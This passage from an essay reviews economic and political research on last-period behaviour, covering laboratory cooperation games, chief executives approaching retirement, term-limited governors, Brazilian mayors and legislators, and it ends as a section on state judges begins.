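Kreps and colleagues theorize that players cooperate early on because they suspect their partner might be a cooperative type. Andreoni and Miller tested this by varying the chance that the suspicion was correct. In one version, a player had a 50% chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat, and in another the chance was 0.1%. In a third, people played 200 single rounds with changing partners, so they could not build a reputation. Cooperation was highest when the computer was a likely partner and lowest when partners kept changing, as the theory predicts.

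But Andreoni and Miller found that the strangers' cooperation did not decline even after 200 rounds, and concluded that some people really are the cooperative type that others pretend to be.

Players may also defect in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma to protect themselves from a partner who is likely to defect, even if they would prefer to cooperate. Embrey and colleagues cite two experiments that were designed to separate this motive from the absence of future rounds and found that people cooperate mainly for strategic reasons.

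In *Strategically Planned Behavior in Public Good Experiments*, people wrote out complete strategies for a game in which each could contribute to a common fund, and a computer played the strategies against each other. After two rounds of revision, most strategies began with a full contribution and then matched what others had given on average. They stopped cooperating in the final period or periods whatever had happened before, so people had planned to stop and were not just reacting to someone else's defection.

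### Borrowers and hired workers

An expert's client usually cannot cheat in return, so games in which only one side can cheat are closer to the expert's situation. In Camerer and Weigelt's lending game, a lender decides whether to lend and a borrower decides whether to repay in each of eight rounds. A few borrowers have payoffs that make repaying worthwhile regardless of reputation. The others are like the opportunist mechanics and should default increasingly often as the end approaches.

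Play roughly fitted this prediction. To account for the differences, Camerer and Weigelt had to assume that players came in believing there was about a 17% chance that people would cooperate even when they had no reason to. The model did less well in a later test, where experimenters changed the borrowers' payoffs and behaviour shifted in a direction the model does not predict.

Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, created a small labour market with seven firms and ten workers. In each of 15 periods, a firm could hire one worker at a wage it had to pay regardless of the result. The worker then chose an effort from 1 to 10. Each unit of effort raised the firm's profit by 10, and higher effort cost the worker more. Selfish workers would choose 1 in the last period and, by backward induction, in every earlier period.

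Each worker had a fixed identification number, so firms could return to workers who had served them well and drop those who had not. Effort averaged 6.9, rising gradually over most of the experiment and falling in the final periods.

A follow-up shows that the drop depends on reputation. Brown, Falk and Fehr (2011), in *Competition and Relational Contracts*, reversed the numbers of firms and workers, so that ten firms competed for seven workers. In one version the workers kept their identification numbers (IDs), and in another the IDs changed every period, so nobody could build a reputation. Effort averaged 6.7 with fixed IDs and 4.9 with changing ones. With changing IDs it stayed roughly level, while with fixed IDs it rose slightly until period 11 and then fell substantially. If workers had grown tired or bored, effort should have fallen in both versions.

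The fall also began earlier and went further than in the original market, where workers were plentiful. This fits a 1984 argument by the economists Shapiro and Stiglitz, which Brown and colleagues cite, that a worker who can easily find another job has less to lose by shirking. Firms also changed their behaviour in the last period, when the wages they offered existing workers depended less on those workers' earlier effort.

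Effort of 4.9 is far above the minimum, even though no reputation was at stake. Workers tried harder when firms paid them more, even if the firm could not recognise them later. Holmstrom's manager has no such motive to return higher pay with effort. Workers in the market of Brown and colleagues also have no hidden talent to prove, so the drop in effort reflects the loss of a valuable relationship, not the end of learning about ability. *Career concerns incentives* (Koch, Morgenstern and Raab, 2009) reports a laboratory experiment that tested career concerns directly.

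### Students with little at stake

The people in these experiments were mostly students playing for modest sums, about $19 each in Dal Bó's study and about $20 an hour in the study by Brown and colleagues. A retiring executive might gain millions by cheating, or might refuse because of professional standards that the students were not asked to uphold. Larger gains would make cheating more likely and professional standards would make it less likely, so the laboratory rates are a poor guide to how many real experts would cheat at the end.

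The rates also depend on who takes part. Dal Bó found that economics students cooperated less than others when the game had a known end, but about as much when it had a random one. Brown and colleagues excluded students of economics and psychology. Their instructions described buyers, sellers and quality in neutral terms. Each buyer learned exactly what quality the seller had delivered, which patients and car owners often never learn.

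Laboratory players also go through the same ending many times, while most executives retire once. In the experiments that Embrey and colleagues reanalysed, between 10% and 37% of players cooperated in the last round of their first game. Those beginners may resemble a first-time retiree more closely than practised players do, although a retiree has had years to think about the date and has probably watched colleagues leave.

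## Company records of chief executives close to retirement

A chief executive nearing retirement has far more at stake than a student in a laboratory experiment, and her company publishes accounts for her final years in charge. But retirement dates are not random, and nobody can observe what she would have done with ten more years in the job. Economists have disagreed since the early 1990s about whether chief executives behave differently near retirement, and much of the argument has been about research spending.

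### Why research spending is the usual test

Spending on research and development (R&D) lowers a company's profit that year and may bring in nothing for years. Du and Lin (2011), in *CEO Turnover, Equity-Based Compensation And Firm's Investment Decisions*, cite an estimate that the benefits of R&D last five to ten years and those of advertising one to five. US accounting rules make companies subtract both expenses from profit immediately, because the benefits are too uncertain to count as assets. Companies subtract the cost of a factory gradually, over the factory's life.

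Suppose a chief executive earns a bonus of 1% of each year's profit and will retire in December. Research costing $10 million would bring later profits worth $15 million today. If she cancels it, this year's profit rises by $10 million and her bonus by $100,000, but the company ends up $5 million worse off. If she were staying another ten years, the lost profits would lower her later bonuses and damage her reputation. If the company spreads the cost of a $10 million factory over ten years, cancelling it would tempt her less, because this year's profit would rise by only $1 million and her bonus by $10,000. A departing chief executive who wants a bigger bonus is therefore likely to cut research and advertising before factories.

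Owning shares in the company can remove the temptation. If she holds 1% of the shares and investors realise that the cut has cost the company $5 million, she loses $50,000, which is less than the bonus. With 3% she loses $150,000, which is more than the bonus. But this works only if investors recognise the damage before she sells. If they mistake the higher profit for good news, her shares rise in value, and the more she owns, the more she gains from the cut.

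### The dispute over research cuts

Dechow and Sloan (1991), in *Executive incentives and the horizon problem*, studied companies in industries that depend on continuing R&D. Chief executives spent less on R&D in their final years in office, and those who owned shares cut it less. Dechow and Sloan found no sign that the cuts were linked to poor company performance or to lower spending on assets such as factories. One would expect this pattern if executives were protecting their bonuses.

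Gibbons and Murphy (1992), in *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, also expected chief executives to spend less on research and advertising as they neared retirement. They first showed that the typical executive will leave before many investments pay off, that profit-based bonuses are an important part of executive pay, and that executives respond to such bonuses in predictable ways. But they found that this spending tended to be highest in a chief executive's final years, which they called surprising.

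Chief executives may be holding back spending in their last years even when it is high. Kalyta (2006), in *Accounting Discretion, Horizon Problem, and CEO Retirement Benefits*, reports that Gibbons and Murphy also found research intensity grew more slowly as retirement approached. A research budget that grows by 10% a year and then by 2% is largest in the final year, even if the chief executive has been holding it back. Investment may also be high in those years because chief executives invest more the longer they stay, a finding by Pan, Wang and Weisbach that Aktas, Boone and colleagues (2019) cite in *Reductions in CEO Career Horizons and Corporate Policies*.

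Murphy and Zimmerman (1993) attributed cuts in research before a chief executive's departure to poor performance. A company in trouble spends less on research and is also more likely to replace its chief executive, so research can fall just before a departure even if the departure didn't cause the cut. As Du and Lin recount, Murphy and Zimmerman studied changes of chief executive between 1971 and 1989 at companies in the annual pay surveys of *Forbes* magazine. On average, departing chief executives did not cut research in their last full year or in the year of the handover, but their successors cut it over the next four years.

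Murphy and Zimmerman also found that spending on research and advertising fell around the handover at companies that had done badly, but did not change significantly at those that had done well. In the year of the handover, research spending fell at struggling companies whose chief executives left outside the normal retirement pattern. If a short horizon caused the cuts, they should instead have been largest when a chief executive retired at the normal age, because she would have known the date for years. These results contradict Dechow and Sloan, who had found no link between the cuts and poor performance.

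Cazier (2011), in *Measuring R&D curtailment among short-horizon CEOs*, traced the disagreement to research methods. Most of the evidence for cuts came from studies that compared different chief executives and found lower research spending at companies whose leaders were older or had served longer. Such comparisons can mislead. If a software company with a 45-year-old chief executive always spends 15% of its revenue on research, and a cement company with a 63-year-old one always spends 1%, a researcher who compares them might conclude that chief executives cut research as they age, even though neither company has changed the share it spends.

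The cuts disappeared when Cazier followed the same chief executives over time, using a broad sample from the S&P 1500 index of US companies. This is the strongest evidence against the original finding, because lasting differences between companies cannot affect it. Trends within a career still could. If investment normally rises with time in office, that rise could offset a real cut in a chief executive's last years.

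### Contracts that set the date in advance

Retirement records rarely show when a chief executive first knew she was leaving. A fixed-term contract gives a date that both she and the board knew from the start, but it also makes dismissing her before then expensive. Cziraki and Xu (2014), in *CEO Job Security and Risk-Taking*, give the example of John Mack, who signed a five-year contract with Morgan Stanley in 2005. Dismissing him would have cost the bank more than $182 million in 2006 and about $45 million in 2009.

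The economist Moqi Xu collected 3,717 employment contracts and summaries of contract terms from 2,371 US companies, covering 1989 to 2008. According to strategy+business' *How CEO Security Affects Investment Strategies*, chief executives spent 20% more on capital projects in the first year of a five-year contract than in the last. Investment fell by 8% in the next-to-last year and by another 9% in the final year. Those two falls account for almost the whole gap, which suggests that spending stayed roughly level until the last two years. The cuts did not make the companies more profitable.

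Chief executives without a fixed term, whom the board could dismiss at any time, invested much less throughout. Like the mechanic whose business might close in any period, they had less reason to wait for a distant reward.

Cziraki and Xu followed individual chief executives through 3,954 fixed-term contracts. Because a renewal extends the time left on a contract, they could separate the effect of having little time left from that of having served a long time. Each year closer to expiry made a departure about 21% more likely. When the risk of departure rose by one standard deviation, capital spending fell slightly, by 5% of its standard deviation. Profitability and share returns did not change.

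Contracts usually come up for renewal when they expire, however, so a chief executive who hopes for another term still has a reputation to protect. Only 28 of the contracts referred to the executive's age. Cziraki and Groen-Xu (2020), in *CEO Turnover and Volatility under Long-Term Employment Contracts*, found that as a contract nears expiry, performance has more influence on whether the chief executive leaves. Her reputation therefore matters more than it did earlier in the contract, whereas in a true last period it would matter less.

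The contracts are a better test of the theories about renewal. Berck and Lipow's model predicts that weak managers gamble to save their jobs, and Iossa and Rey's predicts that agents invest more as renewal approaches. Cziraki and Xu found the reverse of both. Share prices fluctuated less in the last year of a contract, and the chief executives most likely to leave reduced risk the most. A cautious executive might well avoid new projects at this stage, because they often lose money at first and a board about to decide on her contract could mistake those losses for incompetence.

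Some chief executives also inflate profits to impress the board. *CEO Employment Contract Horizon and Financial Reporting Discretion* reports that chief executives overstate profits more aggressively early in their first contract than later in it. This fits Holmstrom's career-concerns model, in which early results most influence an employer's opinion.

It is also unclear whether the fall in investment harms shareholders. *The costs and benefits of long-term CEO contracts* (2011), based on the same 3,717 contracts, found that chief executives on short contracts bought fewer companies but chose them better. Those on long contracts invested more and received more pay rises and perks. Overall, companies with long contracts did not differ in value from those with short ones.

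### Illness and bereavement

An unexpected illness comes closer to an experiment, because it can shorten a career for reasons unrelated to the company. Aktas and colleagues searched news reports on the chief executives of US listed companies from 1992 to 2015. They found 60 who had fallen seriously ill, or had a close relative fall ill or die, and had stayed in office long enough for the researchers to compare their decisions before and after. These executives left office sooner than others.

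These executives' companies cut R&D spending by 0.75% of total assets and capital spending by 1.84%, compared with similar companies. Before the illness or death, they spent 6.52% of assets on R&D and 3.10% on capital projects, so the cuts amounted to about a ninth of R&D spending and more than half of capital spending. They paid out more to shareholders in dividends and share buybacks. Profitability and share returns improved, and Aktas and colleagues found no increase in accounting manipulation or in the executives' pay.

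Executives chasing a last bonus would have cut research hardest, because it reduces current profit the most, so that motive does not seem to explain this pattern. Aktas and colleagues suggest that a chief executive with less of a career to protect has less reason to hoard cash or spend it on unnecessary projects. Performance improved mainly among those who had expected to stay longest and so had the most years to lose. That supports an explanation based on time horizon, although executives with less time left also cut investment.

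Illness and grief also change people in other ways. A chief executive having cancer treatment may start fewer projects because she is tired, or because work matters less to her. The sample also leaves out 16 cases in which the company replaced the chief executive within a year, so it over-represents people who were well enough to carry on. With only 60 cases, the study is better evidence that investment falls after such a shock than of why it falls.

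### Inflating profits before retirement

A chief executive can also raise reported profit without cutting anything, because profit depends partly on estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. These estimates are one reason reported profit differs from the cash a company takes in, a difference accountants call accruals. Researchers predict a company's normal accruals from figures such as its sales growth and equipment, and treat the unexplained remainder as a sign that the manager used discretion. The measure is rough, because an unusual year can also produce a remainder.

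Most studies have found no sign that chief executives inflate profits before they leave. Kalyta cites Pourciau (1993), who found that departing executives made accounting choices that lowered profits in their last year, and Wells (2002), who found little evidence of inflation at Australian companies. Kalyta suspected that these studies had missed an important difference between executives' pensions. Some depend on salary alone, while others also depend on the executive's last few bonuses, which in turn depend on the company's profits.

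Kalyta gives the example of a chief executive who retires at 60 after 20 years, on a salary of $1 million. Her annual pension is 2% of her final year's pay for each year of service. Without a bonus in that year, she gets $400,000 a year, which is worth about $5.6 million if she lives to 85. A final bonus of $1 million doubles the pension, so the bonus is worth about $6.6 million to her.

In the 2006 study, Kalyta examined 60 large Canadian companies between 1997 and 2003. Of the 73 chief executives who retired, 34 had pensions that depended on company profits. Discretionary accruals were higher in the final years before retirement only in this group. In a later paper with the same title, Kalyta (2009) found the same pattern among retired chief executives of Fortune 1000 companies. Share price reactions were also negative when executives with such pensions retired, possibly because investors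 may have begun to doubt the profits reported in those final years.

These executives stood to gain unusually large sums by inflating profits just when they had the least future to lose. A chief executive with ten years ahead of her might have done the same for $6.6 million, but the pension formula gives her no comparable reward until the end. The clearest evidence of manipulation before retirement therefore shows that a badly designed pension can encourage it. It is weaker evidence that executives manipulate profits because their reputation will soon stop mattering, since executives with ordinary pensions were also about to retire and showed no such pattern.

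### Selling the company at 65

When one company buys another, the chief executive of the acquired company usually loses her job and rarely finds another at a public company. A 55-year-old who accepts an offer might lose ten years of work, while a 64-year-old might lose only one. The younger executive therefore has more reason to resist a sale, even one that would benefit the shareholders. That benefit can be large. *CEO Preferences and Acquisitions* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2015) reports that between 1990 and 2012 the median buyer paid 36% more than the earlier share price.

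Jenter and Lewellen looked for a change in takeover activity at 65, when an unusually large share of people retire. Quartz's *A company's best dealmaking asset is a 65-year-old CEO* gives a chief executive's chance of retiring as about 13% at 63, almost 21% at 65 and 17% after that. Among US public companies from 1989 to 2007, the yearly chance of a successful takeover was about 4.4% when the chief executive was just below retirement age and 5.8% when the chief executive was between 64 and 66. Most of the increase came abruptly at retirement age, so ageing, which is gradual, is an unlikely explanation.

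Jenter and Lewellen found that buyers paid about the same premium whatever the chief executive's age, which suggests that those close to retirement weren't selling too cheaply because they were eager to leave. They also found little evidence that companies were selling because they had no successor, or that the executives wanted to turn their shares into cash. The increase in sales near retirement age was much smaller at companies with stronger oversight, where younger chief executives sold more often. They conclude that younger executives block some good deals to keep their jobs, and that weak boards let them.

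As with some of Maskin and Tirole's officials, the approaching end seems to improve decisions, here because the chief executive no longer has a job worth defending. Aktas and colleagues found no similar increase in sales of companies after an illness or death. They suggest that a sudden shock leaves no time for the planning a sale requires.

### Who decides on the cuts

A company's research budget is public, so a board can see when a chief executive cuts it. In *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem*, Ramanan and Gong therefore doubt that cuts before retirement are a way of cheating shareholders, and argue that shareholders may want the cuts.

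In one model, a retiring chief executive learns privately whether a research project is going well. She announces good news but hides bad news until she has sold her shares. If the project is a drug that has failed, the company has to keep spending money on it to hide the failure. The larger the project, the more her silence supports the share price and the more money the company wastes. Shareholders who foresee this prefer a smaller research programme in her last years.

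Ramanan and Gong cite the drug company Eli Lilly, which in late 2007 published details of six drugs it hoped to launch by 2011. Its chief executive, Sidney Taurel, retired shortly afterwards. Research spending had fallen from 20.75% of revenue in 2005 to 18.76% in 2007, and rose to 21.13% under his successor. These figures fit the model, but they would look the same if a chief executive had cut research to raise his last bonuses and his successor had reversed the cut.

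Share ownership can help tell the two explanations apart. In Ramanan and Gong's model, research falls before retirement even if the chief executive owns the whole company, because she gains from selling her shares at an inflated price. If she is cutting research for a bonus, owning shares should hold her back, as Dechow and Sloan found. Their result favours the bonus explanation only if the cuts were real, and Cazier's work casts doubt on that. In addition, shareholders can demand cuts only if they know that the chief executive is leaving. Most of the executives in the study by Aktas and colleagues kept their bad news private for a time, so their boards are unlikely to have ordered all the cuts that followed.

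Some boards use option grants to discourage chief executives from cutting research before they retire. *CEO horizon problem and characteristics of board of directors and compensation committee* (Liu and Liu, 2020) describes a 2004 study by Cheng, which found that changes in research spending and in option grants moved together when chief executives were close to retirement. An executive who cut research could expect fewer options. If boards commonly do this, research budgets may stay unchanged even where executives would otherwise have been tempted to cut them.

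Liu and Liu looked for research cuts at companies whose boards were likely to be weaker, using 13,606 yearly records from S&P 1500 companies between 1998 and 2011. Retiring chief executives were more likely to cut research if they had more power over the board or the directors had served for a long time. Those at companies with large boards were less likely to manipulate accruals. But Liu and Liu tested six board features against two kinds of behaviour, so some of these links could be due to chance.

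Fang, He and Conyon (2018) found in *The CEO Horizon Problem and Managerial Slack in China* that companies in China, where outside oversight was weaker, wasted more money in a chief executive's last two years in office. They estimated how much a company in given circumstances should need to spend and counted any excess, such as lavish travel and entertainment, as waste. Waste rose less when the chief executive owned shares or the board was more independent.

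The increase was larger at state-owned companies than at private ones. Fang and colleagues had expected this because future employers pay less attention to how managers of state-owned companies have performed. But if reputation matters less to these managers' later careers, it also restrains them less in earlier years, so losing that restraint should change their behavior less. State-owned companies may instead have had weaker controls over expenses, which departing managers were more willing to exploit.

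### How strong the evidence is

There is only weak evidence that chief executives cut research because they are about to retire. The original finding disappears when Cazier compares the same people over time, and the contract studies mostly concern executives who could still win another term. The increase in takeovers at 65 is more convincing because it is abrupt and has few other plausible explanations, but it is evidence of executives giving up a habit that was bad for shareholders. Among US companies, the best evidence of harm is Kalyta's, and it applies only to executives whose pensions rewarded inflated profits.

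Chief executives are also a poor test case for last-period problems. Their boards know roughly when they will leave and can adjust their pay, and their companies publish audited accounts. Many also have something to lose after they retire, such as board seats elsewhere or unvested stock options. An expert without these restraints could behave much worse at the end, and no one could predict that from the company records.

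## Term limits as a natural experiment on elected officials

A chief executive usually has some say in when she leaves, and so does a member of Congress who retires. Alt and colleagues cite several studies of members of the US Congress in their last term before retiring. These members vote less often, and researchers disagree about whether they also vote differently. But politicians who retire may be ill, tired or expecting to lose, and any of these could explain the missed votes.

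A term limit makes a healthy, popular governor leave on the same schedule as a weak one, and everyone knows the date in advance. Economists call this a natural experiment because a rule created for other reasons sorts officials into groups that researchers can compare. The sorting is imperfect because voters still decide who reaches a last term, and researchers have spent much of their effort on that problem.

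### Governors who cannot run again

Besley and Case (1995), in *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?*, compared US governors who could run again with those who could not, using records from 1950 to 1986. Taxes and spending were higher under governors who had reached their limit, but only when the governor was a Democrat. An earlier version of the paper (Besley and Case, 1993) reported that limits also affected minimum wages and workers' compensation rules. The choices of lame-duck Democratic governors hurt their party, which tended to do badly at the polls after their terms.

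Researchers treat higher taxes and spending as a sign of poor performance because US voters tend to punish governors for rapid increases in either. But a Democrat in a last term might raise taxes out of a belief in larger public services. So the result is better evidence that elections restrained governors than that governors did worse work without them.

According to Alt and colleagues, Besley and Case repeated the analysis in 2003 with data up to the mid-1990s, found that the difference had gradually disappeared, and suspected that they had left something out.

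### Separating incentive from competence

Alt and colleagues argue that the missing factor was competence. In the 1950s, most governors with a term limit could serve only one term. Between 1965 and 1992, 14 states, many of them in the South, began to allow two. Sieg and Yoon report in *Estimating Dynamic Games of Electoral Competition to Evaluate Term Limits* that by 2013 only Virginia still had a one-term limit.

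These changes let Alt and colleagues make both comparisons within the same states. To measure the effect of incentives, they compared first-term governors after the change, who could run again, with first-term governors before it, who could not. To measure the effect of competence, they compared first-term lame ducks with second-term lame ducks, who had won another election and had four more years of experience.

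The table gives estimates for 1950 to 2000, except those for borrowing costs, which start in 1973. It compares other governors with first-term governors who could not run again, after allowing for lasting differences between states and each state's own trend.

| Outcome | First term, could run again (incentive) | Second term, could not run again (competence) |
|---|---|---|
| State spending per person | 4.8% lower | 4.1% lower |
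| State taxes per person | 3.9% lower | 3.0% lower |
| State's borrowing cost | 0.058 percentage points lower | 0.068 percentage points lower |
| Economic growth | 0.66 percentage points higher | 0.45 percentage points higher |

The incentive effect on growth is large, about a quarter of the average growth rate. The estimate of the competence effect is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

A lame duck in a one-term state spent 4.8% more than a first-term governor who could run again. A second-term lame duck spent only 0.7% more, because greater competence offset most of the lost incentive. As states switched to two-term limits, more lame ducks were experienced governors who had won re-election, so the average gap between lame ducks and other governors shrank. The original effect therefore faded even though the incentive still mattered.

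The comparison assumes that similar people ran for governor before and after the change. If the prospect of a second term attracted more able candidates, part of the apparent incentive effect is due to a difference in talent. Governors' earlier political experience rose by slightly less than two years after the change, but that could be chance. A state might also have relaxed its limit because voters liked the current governor. When Alt and colleagues left out the governors in office at the time, the incentive effect grew to 6.5% for spending and 0.82 percentage points for growth, so popular incumbents do not explain the result.

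A separate comparison of second-term governors supports the incentive effect less consistently. Taxes were about 3% higher and borrowing costs 0.12 percentage points higher under governors who had reached a two-term limit than under those in states with no limit. The differences in spending and growth were too small to distinguish from chance.

### Audited theft by Brazilian mayors

Theft is clearer evidence of misconduct than a tax increase, which a governor may have good reasons to make. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2010) measured theft by Brazilian mayors using audits of how municipalities spent federal money, which the federal government began in 2003. A 1997 constitutional amendment had allowed mayors to run for a second consecutive term, starting with the 2000 election. During the 2001–2004 term, first-term mayors could therefore run again, while second-term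 mayors could not.

Ferraz and Finan used the audit reports to estimate the share of federal money that each municipality had lost to rigged purchasing, diverted funds and inflated bills. Some officials used fake receipts or paid companies that existed only on paper. First-term mayors stole 27% less than second-term mayors in the same state whose municipalities were audited at the same time. The difference was about $55,000, or just under 3% of the $2 million that an average municipality received.

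Second-term mayors had won an extra election, so they may have been more skilled at politics and perhaps at stealing. But the gap was just as large when Ferraz and Finan compared them only with first-term mayors who later won re-election. The gap also remained between mayors with equal political experience, although this does not entirely rule out that mayors learn to steal with practice.

Two other results fit the incentive explanation. The gap did not extend to forms of mismanagement that voters were unlikely to notice. Mayors who could run again were also much more likely to attract federal money for public works, and their advantage grew as the election approached, a pattern that learning to steal would not explain.

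In municipalities without local media, second-term mayors stole 9 percentage points more of the federal money than first-term mayors did, but the two groups stole similar shares where there was local media or a public prosecutor. Newspapers can expose, and prosecutors can charge, a mayor in any term, so losing the chance of re-election matters less where either is present. It is less clear how voters without local media knew enough to discipline first-term mayors. Ferraz and Finan assume that voters can infer theft from missing public services.

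### The same legislators before and after

The studies of governors and mayors compare different people, but many term limits in US state legislatures allow three or more terms, so researchers can compare a legislator with her earlier self. Political scientists have made this comparison with 30 years of records on about 6,200 legislators in 14 states. They measured how each legislator's activity changed in her final term, then subtracted the change among colleagues in the same chamber who could still run.

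Legislators normally missed about 10% of recorded votes, but in their final term they missed 12.7%, an increase of more than a quarter. They also sponsored about 1.6 fewer bills than the average of 27. Their committee work fell by about 8% on a scale that gives one point for committee membership, two for vice-chair and three for chair. Party leaders influence who sits on committees and may give the seats to members who still need to impress voters, but legislators decide for themselves whether to vote.

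The apparent cuts in research disappeared when Cazier followed the same chief executives over time, but legislators' activity still falls when the same legislators are followed in this way. It also falls relative to that of legislators in New York and Texas who have served equally long but face no limit. The fall is larger in this second comparison, possibly because colleagues in term-limited chambers are already doing less as their own limits approach.

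When legislators could not run again, their bill sponsorship and committee work fell by 6% to 8% from earlier terms, far less than the collapse in cooperation at the end of laboratory games. The records leave out other kinds of work, so a legislator who sponsors fewer bills may be helping constituents with their problems instead, or may be working less.

Legislators' votes did not become more extreme or more moderate. On interest-group scores, which run from 0 to 100, most changes were smaller than one point. These are party averages, however, so individual legislators could have moved in opposite directions.

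### How many governors need an election to make them work

Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2019), in *A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability*, estimated how many governors work hard only to win another term. They used structural estimation, in which researchers write down a model of how people decide, find the values that best fit the data, and then use the model to predict behaviour under other rules. In this model, some governors always work hard, and the rest do so only if the benefit to them outweighs the effort. Voters see results, which depend partly on luck.

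The data are opinion polls on 93 governors with two-term limits, nearly all from 1978 to 2014. The model's estimates imply that 52 out of 100 new governors work hard whatever the term-limit rule. Of the other 48, about 13 work hard in their first term to win a second, which makes 65 in all. Voters re-elect hard workers more often, so about 60% of second-term governors work hard even though none of them can run again.

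The drop from 65% to 60% is small because voters tend to re-elect governors who work hard, which offsets most of the effect of the lost incentive. Under a one-term limit, only 52% of governors would work hard. In the polls, Aruoba and colleagues found no significant difference in approval between first-term and second-term governors. According to the model, a two-term limit leaves voters 4.2% better off than a one-term limit, and most of the gain comes from extra effort in the first term.

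The model also suggests why elections motivate so few of the governors who need an incentive to work hard. A governor who works hard has a 72% chance of re-election, but one who does not still has a 45% chance. Even if voters could observe effort directly, only 42% of the governors who need an incentive would work hard, because election results also depend heavily on luck. All of them would work hard if voters could observe effort and luck played no part.

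The 52% estimate is one of the few attempts to quantify intrinsic motivation among real officials, but it depends heavily on the model. Aruoba and colleagues assume there are only two kinds of governor and tell them apart by how approval changes between terms, so a governor whom voters have grown tired of would look like one who has stopped trying. When they used income growth instead of approval, the estimated share of reluctant governors whom elections motivate fell from 27% to 9%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

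### A limit that does not end the career

Some term-limited officials still have a political future. Brazilian mayors can return after sitting out one term, but only 12% of those in their second term in 2001–2004 won the office again in 2008, and only 9% ran for higher office. Ferraz and Finan conclude that most behaved as if their careers were ending. If some were still protecting a reputation, the true effect of having none to protect is larger than 27%.

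State legislators' records support this reasoning. Activity fell further under lifetime limits than where legislators could return after a break. It also fell further in California and Oklahoma, where legislators who reach the limit can never run for either chamber again. Legislators elsewhere can move to the other chamber, so voters may judge them again within a few years.

An official who can never run again still has a reason to care what voters think if he expects a relative to run next. *The Families that Stay Together* (2025), a study of political dynasties in the Philippines, describes an argument by Querubin that term limits there strengthened the families they were supposed to weaken. Officials who reached their limit put forward relatives to replace them, and family members then took turns in office. Challengers preferred to wait for the limit rather than run against a sitting member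 of a dynasty, so elections in the meantime became less competitive. Other researchers dispute that term limits were the main cause of the rise in dynasties.

### How voters prepare for a last term

Customers who foresaw that the mechanic would cheat in his last period stayed away. Voters could likewise refuse to re-elect a governor whose next term would be the last. But the term before it would then become the last, and by backward induction every term limit would become a one-term limit. Alt and colleagues explain that voters do not do this because a proven governor who makes less effort may still be better than an unknown newcomer. In some circumstances, though, voters may do better to replace a trusted official. *Replacement and Reputation* (2025), a theoretical study of how effort changes over a political career, describes voters who replace incumbents despite their good reputations.

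Voters can also keep the governor and limit what the governor can do. Schelker (2011), in *Lame Ducks and Divided Government*, argues that they do this by electing a legislature from the other party, which forces a lame duck to compromise. In Schelker's data on 48 US states from 1975 to 2000, about half the time no single party held the governorship and both chambers of the legislature. Such divided government was 9 to 15 percentage points more likely when the governor was a lame duck.

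Schelker found no similar effect for re-elected governors in states without limits, so voters were probably not reacting to a governor's long stay in office. He also found no significant effect in final terms that ended because the governor lost or chose not to run. Voters usually cannot be sure in advance that such a term will be the last, so these results suggest that they respond to an end they can foresee.

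This explanation requires voters to know about the limit and vote for legislators they might otherwise reject, which is a lot to expect. A departing governor might also campaign less for the party's other candidates, which would produce the same pattern. If Schelker is right, however, lame ducks behave better than they would if voters had not prepared for them. A study that ignored divided government would therefore underestimate the effect of being barred from re-election, but Alt and colleagues allow for it in their comparisons.

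### The case for letting officials stop worrying about votes

Smart and Sturm defend term limits because unlimited re-election pushes good politicians, as well as bad ones, towards the safe policy. Voters would gain by promising not to keep any politician too long, because politicians would then have less to lose by being honest. But nobody would believe that promise without a term limit to make it binding, since voters would later want to keep a politician they liked.

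An example with invented numbers shows how this can help. Suppose the safe policy is right 70% of the time. Half of the politicians are public-spirited and want whatever is right. The other half are biased towards the risky policy and would make the right choice 60% of the time if they followed their own preferences. Without a limit, all of them choose the safe policy to keep their jobs, so voters get the right decision 70% of the time.

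With a two-term limit, politicians follow their own preferences from the start, because getting their way now is worth more to them than getting it in one later term. First-term decisions are right 80% of the time. Voters re-elect politicians who chose the safe policy, because public-spirited politicians choose it more often than biased ones do. This raises the public-spirited share from 50% in the first term to 70% in the second, where decisions are right 88% of the time even though the politicians making them don't face the voters again.

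The result holds only if enough politicians are public-spirited. If only 10% were, first-term decisions would be right 64% of the time and second-term decisions 68%, both worse than the safe policy. The argument also assumes that voters seldom learn before the election whether a decision was right, and that politicians care more about policy than about the salary and status of office. If politicians value the job highly enough, they will hide their preferences in the first term to win a second, and a one-term limit may then be best for voters.

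List and Sturm, cited by Schelker, found that governors used environmental policies to attract voters when they could run again and adopted them much less often when they could not. Such policies might benefit the public or only please a vocal group, so their decline in last terms does not show whether voters are worse off.

Smart and Sturm also predict that voters will be better off in a politician's last term than in the first, since otherwise voters would not re-elect anyone. They acknowledge that the Brazilian audits seem to contradict this. They suggest that voters may be less rational than the model assumes, or that the mayors who steal more may also be better at something else, such as attracting companies to the area, which may bring them more bribes as well. The US evidence does not show better last terms either. Alt and colleagues estimate that second-term lame ducks did about as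 well as first-term governors who could run again.

Comparing term limits with unlimited re-election is a fairer test of the case for limits. Aruoba and colleagues report that in Sieg and Yoon's structural model, a two-term limit generally leaves voters worse off, by up to 6%, unless voters tire of politicians who stay too long. The higher taxes and borrowing costs in states with two-term limits also suggest that limits hurt voters. But the benefit that Smart and Sturm describe comes from decisions that voters cannot judge at the time, and tax rates do not show whether a governor made those decisions well. The stable voting records of state legislators are also consistent with Smart and Sturm's argument, because politicians whom a limit frees to follow their own preferences from the start have no reason to vote differently at the end.

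## Court decisions by judges in their last term

Some officials in Maskin and Tirole's model make better decisions in their final period because they no longer have to do what voters expect. Judges are a natural group in which to look for this effect, since their job is to apply the law even when the result is unpopular. Their votes are also public. Many US states make judges retire at a fixed age, so they know years ahead which term will be their last.

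### How US state judges keep their seats

Most US state judges serve fixed terms and need approval to stay on. In 2019, 38 states required appeal judges to win an election to keep their seats, and eight required reappointment by the governor or the legislature, according to *Judicial Accountability and Racial Disparity in Criminal Appeals* (Harvey and Yntiso, 2021).

Some elections threaten a judge much more than others. In a contested election, which can be partisan (with party labels on the ballot) or nonpartisan, an opponent can run against the judge. In a retention election, voters decide only whether to keep the judge. Shepherd (2009), in *Are Appointed Judges Strategic Too?*, reports that 45.5% of sitting judges who ran in partisan elections in 2000 lost, compared with 8% in nonpartisan ones. In retention elections in ten states between 1964 and 1998, only about 1% lost.

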